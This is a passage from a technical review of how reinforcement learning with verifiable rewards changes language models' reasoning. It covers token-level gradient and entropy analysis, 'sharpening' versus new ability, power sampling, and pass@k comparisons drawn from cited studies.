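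The same problem affects the one test outside the Qwen architecture. ReasonMaxxer raised Mistral-7B from 19.9% to 31.7% on MATH-500, while SimpleRL reached only 21.2%. But all three versions scored between 7% and 8% on the much easier GSM8K, so the evaluation probably missed many correct answers. This test is therefore weak evidence about whether the method works equally well on other model families.

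### Whether ReasonMaxxer does without reinforcement learning

The method samples answers from the model, checks them automatically and turns the results into advantages. These steps are the main parts of GRPO, although Akgül and colleagues call their method RL-free.

The updates also begin the same way. The gradient of GRPO's unclipped objective for one token is

$$\nabla_\theta\,(r_{i,t} A_i) = r_{i,t}\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

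Before the first update, the current model is the one that wrote the answers, so $r_{i,t} = 1$ and the gradient reduces to $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. ReasonMaxxer's loss produces the same update at a marked position, apart from the averaging. ReasonMaxxer therefore resembles a single round of RL on a fixed set of answers, with this update applied only at uncertain positions and a KL penalty at the others.

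ReasonMaxxer leaves out the loop in which the improved model writes new answers and learns from them. SimpleRL sampled roughly 800,000 answers over about 100 steps, while ReasonMaxxer sampled 3,000 and trained on 1,000. If the comparison holds up under better evaluation settings, most of SimpleRL's repeated sampling was unnecessary for reaching its accuracy. This would support the sharpening view for gains of that size, because every token ReasonMaxxer learned from came from an answer the base model wrote.

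The loop may matter more for larger gains. A token with a probability of 0.01 appears rarely in 20 answers, and a strategy that needs several such tokens may not appear at all. With repeated sampling, each round can make the next such token a little more likely to appear. ORZ's lead on the 7B model fits this explanation, but ORZ also trained on 57,000 problems instead of 50. Running ReasonMaxxer again on the same 50 problems, with fresh answers from its improved model, would show how much the loop adds.

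## Theory: why updates concentrate and how small changes redirect whole answers

ReasonMaxxer uses a penalty to keep confident predictions from changing. Ordinary RLVR has no such penalty, but it also leaves most predictions almost unchanged, partly because the softmax function makes the average update small wherever the model is confident.

### The update at one position

Suppose the model samples token $k$ at some position, and the finished answer gets the advantage $A$. Before clipping matters, training raises $A \log p_k$. At temperature 1, $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, so the derivative with respect to each score is

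$$\frac{\partial\,(A \log p_k)}{\partial z_j} = A\,\big(\mathbb{1}[j=k] - p_j\big)$$

The update is thus the advantage times the difference between a one-hot vector, with 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, and the vector of probabilities. If the base model in the "So"/"But" example writes "But" in an answer with an advantage of 1.73, the update is +1.04 for the score of "But", −0.87 for "So" and −0.17 for "Now".

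With an advantage of 1, the squared length of this vector is $1 - 2p_k + \sum_j p_j^2$. Averaging over the tokens that the model might sample gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e_k - p\|^2 = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

This is 0.5 for a 50/50 choice between two tokens and 0.0198 for a 99/1 choice, about 25 times smaller. Qwen3-8B gave its top token more than 99.8% probability at half of positions, and there the value is below 0.004.

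A large update doesn't necessarily produce a lasting change. As with "So" and "Thus" earlier, the updates cancel if every token leads to correct answers equally often, because the average of $e_k - p$ over the sampled tokens is zero. If the choice matters, let $A_j$ be the average advantage of answers that continue with token $j$, and $\bar A$ the average over all tokens. The expected push on token $j$ is then

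$$p_j\,(A_j - \bar A)$$

For training to change a token's probability much, the token must be likely enough for the model to sample it, and it must lead to better or worse results than the alternatives. If the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and their advantages differ by $\Delta$, the expected push on each token's score is $p(1-p)\Delta$ in size. This is 0.25$\Delta$ at 50/50 and 0.0099$\Delta$ at 99/1. Confident predictions are also harder to move, because a small change in the gap between the two scores changes the probability by only $p(1-p)$ times as much. The two effects multiply, so the same difference in advantage initially shifts a 50/50 choice about 640 times as far as a 99/1 choice.

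This helps explain why RLVR tends to change uncertain positions and why it leaves most uncertain positions alone. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same gradient with $A = 1$, but the token comes from the training text. If another model wrote that text, a token to which the model being trained gives a probability of 0.01 could appear in most positions of a certain kind, while that model's own samples would contain it in about one in a hundred of them. That fits the larger and denser changes researchers found after SFT.

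### When the model samples an improbable token

The average of 0.0198 combines two very different values. At a 99/1 position, sampling the likely token gives a squared length of 0.0002, while sampling the unlikely one gives 1.96, almost four times the value for a 50/50 choice. A confident position therefore contributes almost nothing to most updates but occasionally produces one of the largest.

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) extends this result to the rest of the network. It proves that the size of the gradient a token produces at any layer's output lies between two multiples of $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. The proof assumes fixed limits on how much each layer can shrink or amplify a signal. These limits multiply from layer to layer, so the two multiples may be far apart in a deep network. The paper also reports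 more convincing evidence from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model training on logic puzzles, where the gradient over all the weights was roughly proportional to $1 - \pi$.

### How clipping restricts improbable tokens

Clipping limits how much a large update can raise a rare token's probability. In a correct answer, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops receiving gradient once its probability exceeds 0.012, or 0.0128 with clip-higher.

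A rare token also reaches its limit sooner than a likely one. To raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012, its score needs to gain only 0.18 on the alternative's, while going from 0.50 to 0.60 takes a gain of 0.41. The rare token's push is also about twice as large, so it reaches the limit after less than a quarter as much training. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to learning valuable but rare actions, and its training method keeps a reduced gradient beyond the limit.

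Clipping has no effect on the first update on a batch, because every probability ratio is still 1. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that as training repeats updates on the same answers, the ratios of improbable tokens spread out most, so clipping removes more of their gradients. With enough updates per batch, likely tokens can dominate the update instead. Researchers who disagree about whether improbable tokens have too much influence may therefore each be right about their own training setups.

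### How updates affect other positions

So far, the calculation treats the scores at each position as independent. In a real network, they all come from the same weights. The last layer computes the scores as $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the network's internal state at that position. If $g$ is the push on the scores, the gradient for the weight matrix is $g h^\top$, as *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the scores at another position, with state $h'$, by

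$$\Delta z' = \eta\,(h \cdot h')\,g$$

An update that raises the probability of "But" in one answer also raises it wherever the model's internal state is similar, including in answers to other problems. Changes to the earlier layers affect other answers in more complicated ways.

Yang and colleagues measured how strong this effect is. When they updated the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, the tokens above 0.75 changed more than when the model trained on those likely tokens alone. After an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage had become more probable. For confident tokens, the influence of other tokens was thus strong enough to swamp their own training signal. (The team made these measurements with plain gradient descent, which differs from the optimizers that RLVR normally uses.)

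The changes can still be sparse because softmax also dampens these side effects where the model is already confident. Changing the gap between two tokens' scores by 0.5 can turn a 50/50 choice into 62/38, but a 99/1 choice only into 98.4/1.6. To overturn a confident prediction, side effects would have to push the same way over many updates. This buildup is one possible reason DAPO overrides some confident predictions.

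### What makes entropy fall

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, use the same gradient to explain why models often become more certain during training. For small changes $\Delta z_j$ in the scores, the entropy at a position changes by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{j \sim p}\big(\log p_j,\ \Delta z_j\big)$$

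If training mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Raising the scores of unlikely tokens has the opposite effect. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exact threshold for a change to a single token's score. Rewarding the token raises entropy if its probability is below $e^{-H}$ and lowers entropy if it is above. In the "So"/"But" example, the threshold is $e^{-0.943}$, or 0.389. Rewarding "Now" would raise entropy, while rewarding "So" or "But" would lower it, although "But" is only just above the threshold.

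Falling entropy also slows further learning, because $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$ shrinks as the model becomes more certain. Cui and colleagues therefore limit updates from the few tokens with the highest covariance, either by dropping their gradients or by adding a KL penalty to them. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, these methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7B model and 6.4% with a 32B model.

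Tests of the formula have given conflicting results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared the formula's predictions with measured entropy changes across 44 pairs of successive checkpoints. The predicted direction was correct for 42 pairs, and the correlation was 0.968. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between entropy changes and covariances calculated from advantages. Its tentative explanation is that the theory fails because it assumes plain gradient descent.

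The two results may be compatible. The formula that takes score changes as given follows almost directly from calculus, so it should hold whenever the changes are small. Predicting the score changes from the advantages is much harder, because it depends on the optimizer and, as *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) states, on the assumption that each token has an independent score at each position. The predictions in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* matched the size of the changes with a slope of 0.993, which suggests that the test used measured score changes.

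### From one token to a whole answer

A change at a few positions can have a large effect on the whole answer because probabilities multiply along the text. If $y$ is an answer to problem $x$, then $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Taking the difference between two models and averaging over answers from the RL model gives the chain rule for KL divergence, which the cross-sampling bound also relied on:

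$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{RL}}}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{RL}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $P$ stands for the probabilities of whole answers. In the example, the KL from the RL model to the base model is 0.445 nats at one position. If an answer has 40 positions like this one, and the models agree everywhere else, the KL over whole answers is 17.8 nats. If that answer is 4,000 tokens long, the models agree at 99% of its positions.

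The path that takes "But" at all 40 forks has a probability of $0.40^{40}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-16}$, under the base model and $0.85^{40}$, or about 0.0015, under the RL model. RL has made this path about 12 trillion times more likely, even though "But" was the base model's second choice at every fork.

Akgül and colleagues found that almost all promoted tokens were among the base model's five most likely tokens. Even if all of them were, the base model would not necessarily have produced the answer. Someone could sample from it for years without seeing that sequence of tokens.

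But even the base model's most likely path, taking "So" at all 40 forks, has a probability of only $0.50^{40}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-13}$. Many different paths can be correct, and the chance of success is the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of a single path doesn't measure it.

How much the base model can do depends on how many of the forks matter. Suppose an answer is correct exactly when the model writes "But" at certain forks, while the other forks affect only the wording:

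| Forks that matter, out of 40 | Base model's success rate | RL model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.010% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.000000000000012% | 0.15% |

With four important forks, the base model would very probably solve the problem within 256 attempts, and RL would have sharpened an ability the model already had. With ten, the base model would need about 9,500 attempts on average. The ranks, entropies and divergences are the same in all three cases, so no measurement of single positions can distinguish them.

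The DAPO model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8.2% to 44.8%, a 5.5-fold increase that a little over two such forks would produce. But this is an average over 30 problems, and some of them could depend on many more forks.

Uncertainty about tokens can also rise while uncertainty about answers falls. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO version on a set of mathematics problems. Average token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 after RL, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.61 to 0.61. One would expect this if several wordings or methods lead to the same answer.

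### Whether RL can leave the base model's support

A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, the base model's support already contains every finite answer that the generation rules allow, including every correct one. Reweighting answers only within this support therefore wouldn't restrict what RLVR can teach. Answers become impossible only when a rule such as top-p sampling excludes them.

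Wu and colleagues instead call a problem accessible if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds some threshold $\epsilon$. RL can then make an inaccessible problem accessible without changing the support. A finite sample can't prove that this chance is zero, because even 8,192 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.037% (the 95% upper bound). In the ten-fork example, 8,192 attempts would all fail about 42% of the time.

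Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a more practical limit. They show that several common algorithms all maximise some increasing function $h$ of the probability $p$ that the model answers correctly. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, has $h(p) = p$. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers has approximately $h(p) = \log p$, and GRPO has approximately

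$$h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}, \qquad h'(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The result assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and answers newly sampled from the current model, with no clipping or KL penalty. The arcsine form also assumes a large group of answers. Its slope is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%, so GRPO gives the same small improvement about five times as much weight on a problem the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

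If the model never succeeds, however, there is nothing to reinforce, and Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the algorithm can change this. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one about 15% of the time. At 0.01%, about one group in 600 does.

This limits which problems the model can learn from at first, but not necessarily which ones it can eventually solve. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so learning from easier ones may raise its success rate on a harder one until it occasionally solves that problem and can learn from it directly. The theorem doesn't predict how often this happens.

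### Perfect sharpening as a benchmark

Wu and colleagues also work out what sharpening would look like in an ideal case. Let $q$ be the base model's distribution over answers to one problem, and $c$ its success rate, somewhere between 0 and 1. Among all distributions with a success rate of at least $\rho$, where $\rho > c$, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model is

$$\pi(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\rho}{c}\, q(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\rho}{1-c}\, q(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

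To raise the total probability of a correct answer from 10% to 90%, the update makes every correct answer nine times as likely and every wrong one a ninth as likely. The proof assumes that the set of possible answers is finite, that the base model is fixed, and that any distribution over those answers can be chosen. The last assumption doesn't hold for a real network.

The solution also determines what should happen to each token. For $\rho = 1$, Bayes' rule gives

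$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = q(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{s(v)}{\bar s}$$

where $s(v)$ is the base model's chance of success if it writes $v$ next and continues alone, and $\bar s$ is its average chance of success at that position. Suppose the base model in the "So"/"But" example succeeds 2% of the time after "So", 21.25% after "But" and 5% after "Now", which makes 10% overall. Perfect sharpening then produces exactly the RL model's probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05.

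Where the choice of next token doesn't affect the chance of success, the ratio is 1 and the prediction stays the same. So if few tokens matter, sharpening should change few predictions. But RL that adds new abilities could also leave most predictions unchanged, so sparse changes alone are weak evidence for the sharpening view.

A token's rank in the base model is also a poor test of whether its promotion is sharpening. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99 but has a 0.1% chance of success after it, and gives another a probability of 0.01 but has a 90% chance of success after it. Perfect sharpening raises the second token's probability to about 0.90. Even a promotion from deep in the ranking can be pure sharpening, provided that the base model could already finish the solution from that token.

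Making every answer correct also requires only a small change. For a problem that the base model solves with probability $c$, the minimum divergence is $-\log c$, or 2.3 nats when $c$ is 10%. Huan and colleagues measured an average KL of 0.084 per token, which would total 42 nats if it held throughout a 500-token answer. Much of what RL changes may therefore be unnecessary for accuracy, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that most replacements only alter the wording.

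Perfect sharpening cannot lower pass@k, because it raises the success rate on every problem. But Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RL versions on this measure at large $k$, so real training must do something other than reweight answers evenly.

The expected push $p_j(A_j - \bar A)$ suggests one cause. In a simple example, a model chooses between three complete answers, with a separate score for each. Two are correct, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and the third is wrong. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.40 and the expected pushes are +0.18, +0.06 and −0.24. Perfect sharpening would keep the probabilities of the correct answers at a ratio of three to one, but here this ratio grows with every update. The objective that Davis and Recht derive doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the total probability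 of the correct answers. A KL penalty towards the base model would favor keeping the ratio, but DAPO has none.

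## Sampling tests of the sharpening view

Researchers can test the sharpening view by sampling from the base model, but they first have to define sharpening. In one version, RLVR acts like raising the probability of every answer to a power, which favors answers that were already probable. If so, a sampler that does this without training should match the RL model. In a weaker version, the RL model solves only problems that the base model could solve with enough attempts. This could be true even if the first version is false, for example if RLVR promotes correct answers regardless of how probable they were.

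### Power sampling and low temperature

Power sampling draws whole answers from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to problem $x$, the power distribution is

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

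Lowering the temperature to $1/\alpha$ also raises probabilities to the power $\alpha$, but separately at each position. Under the power distribution, the chance of writing token $v$ next also depends on what can follow it:

$$\pi_\alpha(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^\alpha \sum_c p(c \mid x, y_{<t}, v)^\alpha$$

Here $c$ runs over all the ways to finish the answer after $v$. Low-temperature sampling uses only the first factor, without the sum. The sum is large if one continuation has most of the probability and small if the probability is spread over many.

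Suppose an answer can begin with token A or token B. A has probability 0.6, split equally over ten continuations, and B has probability 0.4, with only one continuation.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| Power 4 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

At temperature 1/4, the weights of A and B are $0.6^4 = 0.1296$ and $0.4^4 = 0.0256$. At power 4, the weight of A falls to $10 \times 0.06^4 = 0.00013$, because each of its ten answers has a probability of 0.06, while the weight of B stays at 0.0256.

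Power sampling therefore almost always picks B, the base model's second choice, so a change of the top token at a fork is compatible with sharpening. Sparse changes are too. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a sparse set of high-entropy positions.

However, power sampling never checks whether an answer is correct. If A's ten continuations are ten versions of a correct solution and B leads to a wrong one, the base model is right 60% of the time. Power sampling is right 0.5% of the time, whereas RLVR would learn to prefer A.

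Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, express both kinds of sharpening in one formula. Reinforcement learning with a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has the optimum

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum is a form of the perfect sharpening described in the previous section. If $r = \beta(\alpha - 1)\log p(y)$, the optimum is the power distribution. Power sampling thus corresponds to RL that rewards probable answers instead of correct ones, and it can replace RLVR only to the extent that the probable answers are the correct ones.

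### Power sampling against RL models

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, introduced the method for language models. Exact sampling is impractical because the sum in the denominator covers every possible answer. They use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities, so the sum cancels:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
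3. Replace the old version $y$ with the new version $y'$ with probability $\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right)$, where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ from $y$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

With enough rewrites, the results follow the power distribution. For an answer of average length on MATH-500, the procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

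| Base model | Problems | Base | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% and 86% of the gain from GRPO for two models. But low temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%, so more than half of the gain didn't require sharpening whole answers. On HumanEval, power sampling beat the GRPO models, which had been trained only on mathematics. It also beat the GRPO version of a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, on MATH-500, but GRPO had raised that model's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

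Zhang and colleagues tried the same method with the same exponent on their own pairs of models and got much less from it:

| Base model | Problems | Greedy | Sampling at 0.6 | Power sampling | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 71.80% | 71.10% | 73.45% | 84.37% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 74.60% | 75.98% | 78.53% | 89.26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 46.80% | 46.15% | 49.65% | 59.27% |
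| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 16.67% | 10.00% | 9.58% | 23.13% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% | 22.92% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 20.00% | 16.67% | 26.67% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 23.33% | 20.83% | 20.42% | 26.25% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 17.7%, 19.2% and 26.7% of the RL gain. On AIME, it showed no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, and its one clear improvement only matched greedy decoding.

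The choice of baseline explains part of the gap between 87% and 18%. Zhang and colleagues compare power sampling with a base model sampled at temperature 0.6, which already gets some of the benefit of a low temperature. Karan and Du's recovery rates fall to 61% and 70% when measured from the scores at temperature 1/4. These rates are still far above 25%, so differences in the models, the prompts and the RL training probably matter too.

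The AIME result may also depend on the sampler. Zhang and colleagues divided answers of up to 8,192 tokens into 16 blocks of 512 tokens and kept ten rewrites per block. Longer blocks need more rewrites, as Karan and Du point out, so these answers may have been further from the power distribution. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The power distribution may itself encourage repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and so has a high probability.

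A later paper, also called *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026), improves the sampler. A random cut usually falls inside a routine calculation, so the rewrite keeps the same approach. The new sampler therefore cuts more often where entropy has just risen. Zhou and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier samplers and RL-trained models, including on the 2026 AIME. The earlier experiment that cut answers at jumps in entropy comes from the same paper.

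Zhang and colleagues similarly rewrote only at positions where a classifier predicted a large KL divergence between the base and RL models. On their 120 AIME problems, pass@1 was 9.84%, compared with 10.00% for ordinary sampling. Choosing positions this way was therefore not enough to improve pass@1 for Qwen3-4B with long answers. Running the entropy-based sampler on the same model and problems would show whether its rule for choosing where to rewrite makes the difference.

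### Whether power sampling works by sharpening

Talwar and colleagues find that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In the Metropolis-Hastings method, the old and new versions of a passage can differ by tens of nats in log-probability, so with a high exponent the method almost always keeps the more probable one. The method in *Power-SMC* (2026) is faster because it writes many answers in parallel and periodically replaces improbable ones with copies of probable ones. In a test with 64 parallel answers, the effective number of answers fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final answers had only six distinct beginnings among them.

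If these samplers mostly select probable text, selecting it directly should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues had the model generate 16 answers in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept and copied the four most probable. On MATH-500, this method scored 70.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC, and both methods scored 76.9% with the instruction-trained version.

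*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with power sampling ahead of Best-of-N in all nine comparisons. Best-of-N usually chooses among complete answers. In the experiments by Talwar and colleagues, selection among complete answers scored 67.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, also behind Power-SMC. Selecting repeatedly during generation seems to close the gap, so the results are compatible.

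Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match the target distribution so they could test it without an unreliable sampler. The instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.4% on MATH-500, the best score of any method they tried. Phi-3.5-mini reached 43.6%, below its 46.6% with Power-SMC. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability and the exponent magnifies this effect.

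This collapse is evidence against the first version of the sharpening view. Raising answer probabilities to a power would tend to favor shorter answers, but RLVR often makes answers longer. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues' RL model wrote about twice as many tokens as its base model. Power samplers avoid the collapse because they don't converge, so their success on MATH-500 doesn't show that RLVR approximates the power distribution.

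Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found another mismatch between probability and correctness. They drew eight answers per problem from a base model and chose the final answer by consensus, using either equal weights or weights derived from a power of 4. The power weights lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, in the worst case from 34.1% to 15.7%.

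As in the A/B example, this happens because correct answers are spread over several moderately probable texts, while a wrong answer is concentrated in one. In a representative setting, the power weights raised the total probability of correct answers from 0.433 to 0.464. But the correct answer went from being 0.132 more probable than the most probable wrong answer to being 0.072 less probable.

Yang, Sun and Ma also show that the same exponent changes some problems far more than others. For $\alpha$ close to 1,

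$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha \,\|\, p) \approx \frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}\,\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim p}\big[\log p(y)\big]$$

The strength of the change depends on how much the log-probabilities of the answers vary, not on how often the answers are correct. In RLVR, it depends on the rewards.

Their fix weights each answer by its rank among the eight and limits the advantage of the top ones. It beat equal weights in five of the nine settings, tied in one and never lost by more than about one point. These experiments concern votes among several answers, so they don't contradict the gains Karan and Du found for single answers.

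### Base models at large k

Yue and colleagues tested the weaker version of the sharpening view by comparing the pass@k of base models and their RL versions. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with published RL versions of each. The RL models scored higher at $k = 1$ on all benchmarks, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, the DAPO model and another strong RL model led by nearly 30 points at $k = 1$, but their base models eventually overtook them too.

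Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems each model solved, where its accuracy was above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the base model (leaving out an ambiguous case) and four of six for the RL model. The same crossover appeared in programming, where passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible.

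On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the RL model solved. This is more direct evidence than the pass@k curves, because pass@k would also fall if the RL model solved some new problems but failed on a larger number that the base model could solve. On Minerva, RLVR increased both the number of problems with accuracy near 100% and the number with zero accuracy.

Yue and colleagues also use perplexity to argue that the base model is likely to generate the RL model's answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means more predictable text. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity for the RL model's answers matched the lower part of the range for its own answers.

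Perplexity, which averages over tokens, is a poor measure of whether the base model would write a whole answer. In the 40-fork example, the base model gives 40 of 4,000 tokens a probability of 0.40. If it is certain of the others, the perplexity is $e^{40 \times 0.916/4000}$, or about 1.009, which is close to the minimum of 1, but the probability of the whole answer is only about $10^{-16}$.

None of the simple changes tried in these experiments fully restored the lost coverage. Raising the RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped only slightly. Adding a KL penalty, which might be expected to preserve the base model's variety, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

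RLVR also falls far short of ideal sharpening. For six RL algorithms, the RL model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested, so further training doesn't have to reduce coverage.

The weaker version of the sharpening view can be tested only with a stated number of attempts, because even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Yue and colleagues argue that the base models succeed within a practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

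### Longer training and composed skills

Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could take an RL model past its base. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) claims that it can, stating in its full title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". But in Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@256 on the training problems fell steadily while pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. If *ProRL*'s claim is right, the two studies' runs probably differ in more than the number of training steps.

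A convincing comparison would also need a good prompt for the base model. Yue and colleagues gave the model no worked examples, and it often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. An opening of one or two tokens can greatly raise a base model's accuracy, so a model that fails in many attempts without a single success could be failing because of its prompt rather than because it lacks the ability.

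Other researchers test for new ability by having a model combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in the title of *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that language models "learn new skills in RL by composing old ones". *Select and Improve* summarizes the result as showing that RL can teach a model to compose basic skills it already has.

*Select and Improve* found a narrower effect. Its problems chain calculations over a finite field, each using the previous result. The model was trained with RL on chains of three to five calculations. RL substantially improved accuracy on the longer chains if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two calculations. Without those examples, RL did not improve accuracy, although the model could do each calculation separately.

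The model's initial success rate may explain the disagreement, since a few two-part examples could be enough to produce the first successes that RL needs. Measuring pass@k on the chains before RL in both studies would test this explanation.

The training problems also matter. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the models usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also concludes that training on separate skills may not be enough, and that training on composed tasks improves the separate skills too.

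Even a large gain on problems composed of several parts doesn't show whether the ability is new, because the success rates of the parts multiply. If RL raises the success rate on each of five parts from 30% to 90%, the model solves the whole problem in 59% of attempts, but the base model already solved it in about one attempt in 400.

### RL-REPLACE at 256 attempts

Zhang and colleagues asked whether the RL model's token choices alone could raise accuracy without the full model's loss of coverage. They used RL-REPLACE, which uses the RL model's greedy token only where it differs from the base model's. For each of the 120 AIME problems, they sampled 512 answers from the base model, 512 from the RL model and 256 from RL-REPLACE.

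| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 10.26% | 31.02% | 43.29% | 52.50% | 61.64% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL | 19.77% | 39.41% | 51.85% | 57.10% | 61.40% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL-REPLACE | 18.98% | 41.69% | 54.73% | 60.96% | 67.50% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 19.77% | 38.64% | 50.18% | 58.09% | 68.33% |
| Qwen3-8B | RL | 28.32% | 50.10% | 57.35% | 60.64% | 66.82% |
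| Qwen3-8B | RL-REPLACE | 27.16% | 51.69% | 58.31% | 64.20% | 72.50% |

The base and RL models follow the pattern that Yue and colleagues described, although the base models only just catch up by 256 attempts. RL-REPLACE with Qwen3-4B solved 81 of the 120 problems. It leads the RL model by 6.10 points (95% interval 0.82 to 11.02) and the base model by 5.86 points (95% interval −0.33 to 10.71). The second interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no difference from the base model.

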